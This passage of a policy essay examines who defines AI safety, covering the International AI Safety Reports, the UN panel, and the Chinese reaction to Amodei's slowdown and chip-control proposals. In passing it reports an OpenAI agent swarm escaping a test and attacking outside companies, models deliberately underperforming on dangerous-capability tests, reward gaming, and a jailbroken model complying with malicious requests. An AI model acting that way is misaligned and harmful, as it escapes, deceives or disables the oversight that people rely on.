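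The boundary also affects who gets blamed. The 2025 report discusses malfunctions that cause harm users did not intend. Dobbe replies that once developers know about a type of malfunction, they can foresee the harm, whatever users intended. If this is ignored, the user becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure that someone else was better placed to prevent.

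He concludes that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron, because a tool for every purpose has no defined setting in which anyone could show it to be safe. He would use something simpler for many safety-critical jobs.

Dobbe goes too far in saying that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context, because some hazards follow a model into almost every context. If a model will explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent, it matters little whether the person asking is in a school or a bank. The developer is also in a poor position to analyze millions of workplaces. Testing the model alone makes sense for hazards like the nerve agent, but it fails for hazards like the hospital's, where the harm comes from how the parts interact. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) largely agrees with Dobbe, stating that evaluators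 must examine "the deployed system including model, tools, environment and users, not the model alone".

### Who chose the list of risks?

Dobbe also objects that the 2025 report lists risks without discussing whether the list is complete or how the risks were chosen.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, labor markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, as well as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Nelson was one of its senior advisers, and Dobbe grants that its scope reflects broad social and ecological concerns. The claim that official AI safety ignored social harm in 2025 is wrong about this report.

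Chapter 3, on remedies, supports the critics better, because the technical framing left out remedies more than harms. The chapter was titled "Technical approaches to risk management", and its sections on mitigation covered training more trustworthy models, monitoring and intervention, and technical methods for privacy. Chapter 2 had included market concentration among the risks, but those sections offered little to address it, since competition law is not a technical method.

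The second edition changed both halves. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the chapter simply "Risk management" and add a section on building societal resilience, which includes strengthening critical infrastructure and institutions' capacity to respond. They also list system safety analysis among 14 methods for assessing risk, and explain a technique of Leveson's that looks for accidents arising from interactions between parts that all work. Their glossary now defines safety as being "unlikely to cause harm", with no mention of outputs. But they still define a system as a set of models and software, which would exclude the hospital's pharmacists. Critics took part in this edition. Dobbe reviewed it informally, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him on hazard analysis, was one of its core writers, though this doesn't prove that they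 caused the changes.

In little more than a year, the report's list of harms got shorter, even as it considered a wider range of remedies. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and states that this drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Market concentration and the research divide no longer have their own sections, while labor markets remain and human autonomy has been added.

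Unlike its predecessor, this edition gives reasons for its list, which answers part of Dobbe's complaint. Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation. He argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel, which looks at AI's effects more broadly.

These are decent reasons, but they don't fully explain which harms the safety report covers. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence on AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities is now robust, yet the report includes both. The United Nations panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about environmental effects, partly because nobody measures energy and water use in a standard way. If uncertainty were the test, the safety report would have included the environment too. A better defense is that job losses depend on what the newest models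 can do, while water use depends more on how many data centers people build. This is a plausible reason to leave out water use, but a less plausible one for leaving out bias.

The division of labor also began with a gap, because the safety report dropped these subjects in February 2026 and the UN panel published nothing until July. The panel's report discusses discrimination, privacy and the environment, but none of its seven domain headings mentions copyright. The panel's members also plan a separate brief on AI and the environment.

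Neither edition recommends policies, so the choice of subjects is more important, because it can still influence what ministers worry about.

Company policies show a much clearer pattern of omission. Bengio and colleagues tabulate the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which set out the dangers each company will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. Eleven of the 12 name biological, chemical or similar weapons, while only two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, name unlawful discrimination. Bengio and colleagues also note that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without a person's consent, although both are prominent risks. The safety report, by contrast, discusses such images and calls the harm well documented. The omission therefore depends on who is writing the document and for what purpose, and isn't inevitable when technical people write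 about safety.

### How wide should the field be?

Some critics would settle which harms count by redefining the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, surveillance, economic harm and an AI that escapes control would then all belong equally.

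Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, expect most researchers to agree with this at once, and that is part of their argument. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that really governs how they apply a word. Researchers who say that AI safety is about harm from AI often go on to treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal. Two habits pull them away from the broad view, a focus on catastrophes from future systems and the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. (The second puts the two philosophers at odds with Dobbe, at least in vocabulary, since he wants more safety engineering.)

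They say the choice of definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who works with whom, who gets money and which experts officials consult. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They argue that the broad one shows how work on bias and work on catastrophe are connected, and that it leads people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They want the two research communities to mix more, and both to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

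There is a good case for leaving some harms out, because fields often make progress by narrowing their scope. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the early technical agenda, identified five problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. People with the same training could work on these and check one another's results. The Safety Conception puts a labor economist, a copyright lawyer and someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks in one field, though none of them could review the others' papers. Future catastrophes also have no victims yet to campaign about them, so a field that covers every harm might neglect them in favor of whoever complains loudest today.

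Judging efforts on their merits is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One would prevent 200 wrongful arrests. The other would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 100,000, which saves ten lives on average. No definition of AI safety determines which is better. The broad conception includes both projects, so somebody has to make a value judgment that people in a narrower field avoid by never comparing the two.

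The case for narrowness is persuasive for laboratories and journals, where specialists need common methods, but much weaker for governments. A health ministry consults cardiologists but doesn't let them define illness. Similarly, researchers can keep their specialties as long as officials seeking advice on harm from AI consult more than one specialty. The philosophers' practical point about political discussions therefore holds, but whether the research fields need to merge remains open.

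### Do designers disappear from the definition of AI?

The agenda claim can also apply to a single sentence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four official definitions of AI and argues that the people who build it gradually disappear from the wording. Two definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the others come from the EU's AI Act and the UN panel. He focuses on differences of a few words.

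| Definition | On objectives | On autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN panel, 2026 | not mentioned | "with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

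The 2019 wording referred to people twice, as setting the objectives and, by implication, as the designers. By 2026 both references were gone, and the UN panel says instead that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks this wording draws attention to what the system does and away from the companies that made it do so.

He quotes all four texts accurately, but some of his conclusions are too strong. His own table shows that the movement isn't steady, because the EU put "designed" back in. He writes that no human appears in the UN definition, which is true of the sentences he quotes. But the next sentence describes models learning from "human cultural traces", so people do appear, as a source of data, not as designers.

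The rest of the UN report is harder for Salvaggio to explain. The panel says that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that companies largely design the safety tests they have to pass. Salvaggio praises a line that blames design and deployment decisions for most harm, but in the passage he quotes, that line is about systems of influence and persuasion, so it is narrower than he suggests. *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a critical piece also published by Tech Policy Press, still credits the panel with insisting that AI's outcomes depend on human and institutional choices. Some readers will stop after the definition and miss all this, but the report as a whole doesn't hide the companies' role.

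He has better evidence in the passages on deception. The panel writes that models may "autonomously choose" to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. That wording can lead a reader to ask for a lie detector, when it might be more useful to ask what the company rewarded during training. But naming the developer in every sentence can also mislead, because developers often don't intend or foresee what a model learns to do.

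The OECD's drafters dropped "human-defined" for an ordinary reason, which they explained in a 2024 memorandum. A system's objectives can be implicit in its rules or its training data. For example, a rule that a car must stop at a red light doesn't state the aim of avoiding a crash. Nobody writes out the full objectives of a large language model either, since it learns much of its behavior by imitating text. If a law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a developer could argue that its product had none and was therefore exempt. The Council of Europe likewise saw an advantage in an open-ended definition of AI, since it could cover systems more advanced than those that existed when it was drafted.

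Adding "human-defined" to the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system would apparently create no new legal duties, and it might free some providers from existing ones. That definition decides which products the law covers. The duties fall on people and organizations, chiefly the "provider", whom the same article defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The definition of an AI system leaves out designers because this separate definition covers them. The OECD recommendation and the UN report are not legally binding.

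The fear behind Salvaggio's argument is still reasonable, because companies do try to blame the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a grieving customer about fares, and a Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops developers and users of AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law defines AI much as the OECD did in 2023, with explicit or implicit objectives and varying autonomy, so the legislature kept humans responsible without changing that definition.

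The rest of the argument is about attention, and the panel's wording doesn't seem to have done much damage there so far. Johnson (2026) writes in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that legal responsibility for harm was the main focus on the second day of the first UN summit on AI governance, within a week of the report's publication. To show a real effect, a critic would need something like a law that copied the UN definition and so left out the developer.

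### A test for limits of scope

Every report and every field has to leave things out, so pointing to an omission proves very little. Four questions help to tell a justified limit from an exclusion that serves somebody's interest:

1. Did the people who drew the limit admit it and give a reason?
2. Does the reason, applied evenly, exclude what they excluded and keep what they kept?
3. Does anyone else cover the missing subject, with similar expertise and a similar hearing from governments?
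4. Do the people who drew the limit gain from it?

The fourth question matters most when the answers to the others are poor. A company that tests only for hazards it understands may benefit from that limit even if the limit is justified, and the benefit doesn't prove that the company set the limit for that reason.

The 2026 safety report does well on the first question and only fairly on the second. It gets partial credit on the third because the UN panel now covers most of what the report dropped. It isn't clear what Bengio or his colleagues would gain by ignoring copyright, so the limit on the report's scope looks honest, though a little careless.

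The company frameworks are harder to defend. The companies can say that their frameworks deal with catastrophes and that courts and regulators already handle discrimination, which is a fair reason where those courts and regulators work. But the companies are deciding which harms from their own products to count, and they benefit if "safety" comes to mean the dangers of future models rather than the complaints of people already hurt by current ones. A framework that claims to cover only catastrophic risk is limited in scope, but it excludes other harms from "safety" if the company then cites it as evidence that its products are safe in general.

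The most troubling omission is military AI. The General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel confines it to the non-military domain, and the panel says so plainly. The 2026 safety report has no section on how armed forces use AI either. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, but without a standing scientific panel to advise them. The states that set the UN panel's limits include those with the most advanced military AI, and those states would have had to answer the panel's questions.

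## Why do many in China see Western safety talk as a tool of containment?

The limits on the UN panel suit the states with the most advanced military AI. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees similar self-interest throughout the discussion of AI risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), written for the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, she argues that major powers now compete to define AI risk, each emphasizing the dangers that suit its interests.

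She observes that scientists and officials from China, the United States and Europe repeatedly meet at conferences, agree that AI may threaten human survival and sign a declaration, but their countries then go back to competing. She argues that the threat doesn't unite them because nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest. Physicists can calculate the blast from a nuclear weapon and climate scientists can measure temperatures, so governments could identify those dangers before arguing about remedies. AI experts disagree over whether to fear mass unemployment, biased algorithms or superintelligence, and none can convince the others. Governments can therefore start with a story about risk and then choose the technical threats that fit it.

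In her account, the United States stresses "existential risks" from frontier models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good that a few nations should not monopolize, which challenges Western dominance. Companies do the same on a smaller scale by choosing safety benchmarks that favor their own methods. Whoever gets a definition accepted as the scientific consensus gains influence over markets and rules.

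For Dong, people construct a risk when they choose which danger to name and put first. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality". A town council whose engineers all trained in drainage may rank floods as its top emergency, but the river can still burst its banks. Dong wants research and safeguards to continue however anyone defines the risk. She gives up on a single world framework, though, and would rather have several systems of governance compete and learn from each other.

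Her description is better than her explanation. She says herself that climate science has good measurements and an increasingly solid consensus, yet countries still cooperate badly on climate. Two governments can agree completely about a danger and still race, because each fears what the other will do if it slows down alone. A power may also stress a risk because it has dealt with a similar one before, as European regulators have with data, rather than because it expects to gain. Her remedy suits some problems more than others. Countries can learn from one another's experiments with copyright rules, but if a dangerous model escapes in the country with the weakest rules, every other country has to live with the consequences.

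### A call to slow down, and Beijing's answer

A year after Dong's article, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic gave Chinese critics an unusually clear example to argue about. On September 12, 2026, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He had two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

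He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with attention to how to verify compliance. Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators similar access, while Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

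Amodei also wrote in the essay that a coordinated slowdown would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Reuters reported him as saying that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving that lead. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), he also wrote that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. President Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet days later.

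Someone worried about safety might want both the slowdown and the restrictions, because the restrictions would let the slowdown last longer before China catches up. Suppose American and Chinese labs normally advance at the same speed, and the Americans are eight months ahead. If the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese don't, the gap closes by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. If a chip shortage also cuts Chinese labs to three-quarters speed, the gap lasts 32 months. If the Americans must keep their whole lead, they can slow down only as much as the Chinese do. On this reasoning, chip controls give safety researchers more time by holding China back.

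China's foreign ministry responded on Monday, September 14. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes spokesperson Guo Jiakun calling for the "open and inclusive development of AI" and saying that fear-mongering and confrontation served no one's interest. An editorial in *Global Times*, a combative state-backed tabloid, went further. It described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). That is an accusation of containment, a policy of limiting a rival state's power, in this case by slowing its progress in AI.

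The experts *Global Times* quoted that week made rather different complaints. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) summarizes two of them. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications expert, called Amodei's proposals biased and contradictory and wanted the major AI powers to agree on safety. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI and robotics institute in Shenzhen, suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and would gain if Chinese companies lost access to American technology.

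Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, mainly complained that Americans were taking safety too lightly, which is almost the opposite of accusing them of using it to contain China. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he worried that containing China was taking up so much attention in Washington that safety and long-term risks might be pushed aside. He also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages. The same *Global Times* article listed recent incidents at American AI companies as real warnings.

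Xie Hui, of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, made the most careful version of the case in *中国AI威胁论* ("The China AI threat theory", 2026). Xie accepts that military AI brings serious ethical and legal dangers but objects to a double standard. Reuters had described Chinese work on humanoid robots as preparation for war, although it found no evidence that China had deployed armed humanoids in active units. The same report mentioned that the US Army was exploring humanoid robots for tasks such as reconnaissance. Xie adds that Anthropic works extensively with American national security agencies.

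Xie asks whether people judge a technology's risk by how it is used or by who holds it. Judging by use would mean holding every army to the same rules on human control and legal responsibility, while putting ownership first turns risk assessment into taking sides. Xie also describes a loop in which warnings about China justify restrictions, and the campaign for restrictions makes the warnings seem more necessary.

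Who holds a technology is evidence about how they will use it, so the choice isn't quite so stark. Lock picks are more suspicious in a burglar's bag than in a locksmith's van, but the burglar has a record that a court can check. Anyone who judges a technology by its holder therefore has to provide evidence of the holder's conduct, and examine their own side's conduct in the same way.

### The case for holding back China's chips

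Critics of Amodei could point to his own writing on containment. In June he had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. He wrote that the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". It would be open to new members that met its standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. He also asked democracies to accept limits, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. But for China to join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up high-tech repression, which would mean changing how it rules.

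A month earlier, Anthropic had set out the fullest argument for export controls in *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for American and Chinese AI. The most advanced AI chips come from American companies, and the US government limits their sale to China. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have talent, energy and data but too few chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

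Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close to American ones in two ways. They smuggle chips in or rent them in foreign data centers, which American export law does not cover. They also create thousands of fake accounts on American AI services and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. ChinaTechNews reports that China's commerce ministry denies Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale. Anthropic wants Washington to stop both practices and promote American AI abroad, which it thinks could "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

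The paper gives four reasons for wanting such a lead. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that need. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese state security agencies already use facial recognition on a huge scale. AI will also affect military power, and the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate. Lastly, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

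Only the argument about racing is mainly about safety in the engineering sense, and it has a gap. A two-year lead over China would not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing one another. In his own essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". A country that export controls have set back may also try harder to catch up and take more risks to do it.

Anthropic does offer some technical evidence about Chinese developers. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. An American government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. These are good reasons to ask Chinese labs for better testing, but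 weaker reasons to deny them chips, because limiting a developer's computing power doesn't make its models refuse dangerous requests more often.

Chinese officials and newspapers took Anthropic's paper as an attack. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized Anthropic for advising Washington to slow down China's AI instead of arguing for dialogue. That isn't quite accurate, as the paper supports dialogue too. But a Chinese official may not find this offer of dialogue very attractive when Anthropic also says that talks will go better once China is weaker.

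### Testing the suspicion

Set out in steps, the suspicion looks like this:

1. The Westerners who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe also want to hold back China's AI industry.
2. They or their country would gain from holding it back.
3. The dangers they describe do not justify the restrictions.
4. So the real purpose of the warnings is containment.
5. So China can disregard the warnings as well as the restrictions.

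The opening premise is true of Amodei but not of Westerners in general. The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies, including chip controls. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential risk from AI with two leading Chinese academics, and proposed an international treaty.

The suspicion also fits poorly with the actions of the American government, which runs the export controls. Washington imposed the main restrictions on AI chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and justified them by China's military modernization and human rights abuses. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America ahead, according to a Reuters report that Chen quotes. The government was thus containing China's AI industry without much help from safety warnings, which Trump dismissed. This is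 a problem for Dong too, because her account of what "the US" emphasizes fits some companies and researchers much better than this White House. Safety warnings might still win over people who would not support controls for the sake of rivalry alone, but to show that, a critic would have to find legislators who changed their votes on chips because of the warnings.

The second premise is plainly true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the commercial point from the American side. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

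However, a benefit doesn't prove a motive, and other evidence points away from pure containment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause. A company that only wanted to hold China back would be unlikely to ask for limits on itself, let evaluators into its offices or admit to dangerous incidents involving its own models. But a general slowdown may suit a company in the lead, and a research center at Fudan University noted that Anthropic had attached strict limitations to the pause proposal.

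Some Western critics think the plan helps China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. These opposing criticisms partly reflect which half of the plan each critic has in mind, so they don't prove that it is balanced. A slowdown at American labs would help Chinese labs catch up, while tighter chip controls would make it harder for them to do so.

Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead and gives political reasons for it, whereas the word "tool" in the accusation also suggests something hidden. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again urged coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This position may have faults, but it does not present a political aim as a technical finding. The fairer complaint is that he presents the two policies as a package, so a reader frightened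 by the escaped agents may accept the chip controls without a separate argument for them.

Chinese critics have a stronger case on the third premise, because the two policies address different dangers. The escaped agents belonged to OpenAI, and the AI systems that help build better AI are most advanced at American labs. This evidence supports slowing those labs, whatever China does. The case for chip controls depends mostly on the dangers of repression and war, and on the claim that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how large a lead would matter, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States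 would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. The eight-month lead gives chip controls some connection to safety, but only if American labs use the time to slow down.

Even if the first four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people with selfish motives often tell the truth. A restaurant may report a rival's kitchen to the health inspector out of spite, but the inspector should still check the kitchen, because it may have rats. Likewise, Amodei's share options don't change what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident, and Chinese scientists can study it themselves.

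A proposer's motives and who bears the burden matter more in deciding what to do about a danger than in deciding whether it exists. If the rival restaurant proposed that the inspector close every kitchen on the street except its own, the neighbors would be right to object, whether or not there were rats. Amodei's proposals differ a good deal in how much they favor the side proposing them.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost |
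|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Companies that admit them, starting with Anthropic |
| Limits on pace agreed among democracies | American and allied developers |
| A verified limit that includes China | Developers in both countries |
| Tighter controls on chips | Chinese developers, and American firms that want to sell to them |

The Chinese charge of unfairness fits the last row but not the first two. The third row may be less even-handed than it looks. If both countries halve their speed, American labs keep their lead, and Chinese labs need 16 months instead of eight to reach where American labs are today. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib also thinks Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal, and Beijing would presumably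 call that threat containment too.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had the same difficulty. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised never to get any. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. It had a point, but the danger of radiation was real even though the rules favored the countries that already had bombs. Most governments signed, partly because they got peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament in return. By contrast, Anthropic offers China very little in its paper besides dialogue.

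An unfair remedy can still be right if the danger is great enough and nothing fairer would work. Someone who has read the evidence from Xinjiang may well think the Chinese government doesn't deserve equal treatment. But that is a judgment about a government's conduct, and nobody can reach it by testing AI models.

### What *anquan* covers

The same questions apply to Beijing. Chinese officials refer to AI safety as *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The word can describe what a guard rail provides or what a secret police force provides, so translators have to pick one English word or use both. English speakers also blur the two. Britain's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

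This ambiguity can make agreement look larger than it is. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and some Western observers saw a growing consensus. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", although his company often portrays China as a threat. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks such readings are too hopeful.

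It points to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued in March 2025. These list 31 main risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity and social stability. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. One of the bodies that drafted the standards also helped write sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as a matter of national unity. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had contributed to the standards.

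The project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave only a stock reply about the government's good work. The project asked only a handful of questions, so the text of the standard is better evidence. The standard turns a political decision into a technical procedure, with a question bank, a testing schedule and a result that an engineer can report. A Chinese company can truthfully say that its model passed its safety tests, even though passing depended partly on avoiding opinions about Taiwan that the government rejects. Few American documents contain such a clear example of the content claim.

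Other Chinese documents deal with dangers that a Western safety researcher would recognize. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the same regulator released in September 2025, covers nearly 30 risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the new material, including warnings that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that criminals could misuse open-source models. The framework calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered this attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

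The framework's release and intended audience suggest that it wasn't meant only to impress foreigners. According to Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials wrote it mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. But the framework isn't binding, and the rules that do bind Chinese companies have come mostly from the Party's wish to control political content. Sheehan and Singer also find that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, and Xie cites the three editions in three years as proof that China manages AI risks steadily at home.

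Xie asks whether risk depends on the use or the user, but Beijing itself judges AI risk by the user. As Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, China's minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI in an essay published the same weekend as Amodei's. One was a risk to the security of China's political regime. On this view, a model that writes persuasive political arguments is dangerous when it helps a dissident but an asset when it helps a propaganda office.

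### What Beijing gains from its own proposals

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan favors the United Nations as the main forum, respect for national sovereignty, open-source AI and help for developing countries. At the same event, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation, which China hopes to host in Shanghai.

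Dong would probably agree that her method works well here. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and developing countries far outnumber America's allies. If governments respect each other's sovereignty over AI, nobody abroad has standing to object to the 31 risks. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so as more countries build on open-source AI, more of them depend on Chinese technology. Offers to train officials and build infrastructure earn China goodwill. And if AI ought to be open to everyone, America's chip controls appear to violate that principle.

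Anthropic's paper warns of this last kind of influence. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, cheap Chinese models run in Huawei and Alibaba data centers across much of the developing world, which gives Beijing leverage over those markets. Washington wants the same leverage, and the paper recommends exporting American AI to get it.

None of this makes the Chinese proposals wrong. A country without its own frontier models may benefit from a free Chinese one whatever Beijing's motives, just as an American warning can be true whatever Amodei's motives for giving it. But a rule against restricting technology would be lopsided, because Washington would lose its strongest means of pressure and Beijing would lose much less. Beijing hasn't consistently opposed such restrictions either. In 2025 it limited exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers around the world need for magnets and electronics.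 Beijing's version of AI safety does the most harm to people who aren't its rivals, such as Uyghurs and Chinese critics of the Party, who aren't represented at these conferences.

### Who speaks for China?

Quite a few Chinese views on AI risk are public, and they differ. But a foreigner who reads only the foreign ministry and *Global Times* might conclude that the whole country regards AI safety as an American trick. Nobody can tell from these sources how widely Chinese people share that suspicion, because state media choose which experts to quote and people who disagree have good reasons to stay quiet.

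Several prominent Chinese scientists warn of catastrophe in much the same terms as their Western colleagues. In 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and others in writing a *Science* paper on managing extreme AI risks. Xue and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were the two Chinese guests on Senator Sanders's panel.

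Western safety writing also has a large Chinese readership. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four American essays on advanced AI. One of the essays, an earlier one by Amodei, portrays the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat, and coverage of it alone probably reached more than a million readers. The writers took no position on the essays' claims in 85% of the articles and posts, and many summarized the dangers with evident alarm. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to people discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels are already over a cliff.

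Chinese writers often left out the parts of the essays about China. Competition between the US and China was a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% did for Amodei's essay. One financial news service published a nearly complete translation without the paragraph that singles out the Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". The study attributes this mostly to cautious editors, not to state orders. Many of the readers who took the warnings about AI seriously therefore never saw the passages most likely to make them suspicious, so their sympathy doesn't show how they would have reacted to the full text.

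Other people in China are skeptical for reasons that have little to do with containment. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo, finds that doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people there. Another reason is confidence that if an AI went rogue, the authorities could cut the power, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. This confidence is understandable in a country with such a powerful state, but switching off a machine works only if someone notices the problem before the software copies itself abroad.

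Not all Chinese officials dismiss the danger. Framework 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer note that loss of human control is first on its list. The framework's third edition came out the same month the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering.

The ministry's position and the framework are compatible. Chinese officials can believe both that AI might escape human control and that Amodei's plan would leave their country permanently behind. An American negotiator who mistakes the second belief for a denial of the first could spend a whole meeting trying to prove a danger that the Chinese delegation already accepts, and never discuss the chips.

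## How do development priorities in the Global South change what counts as AI risk?

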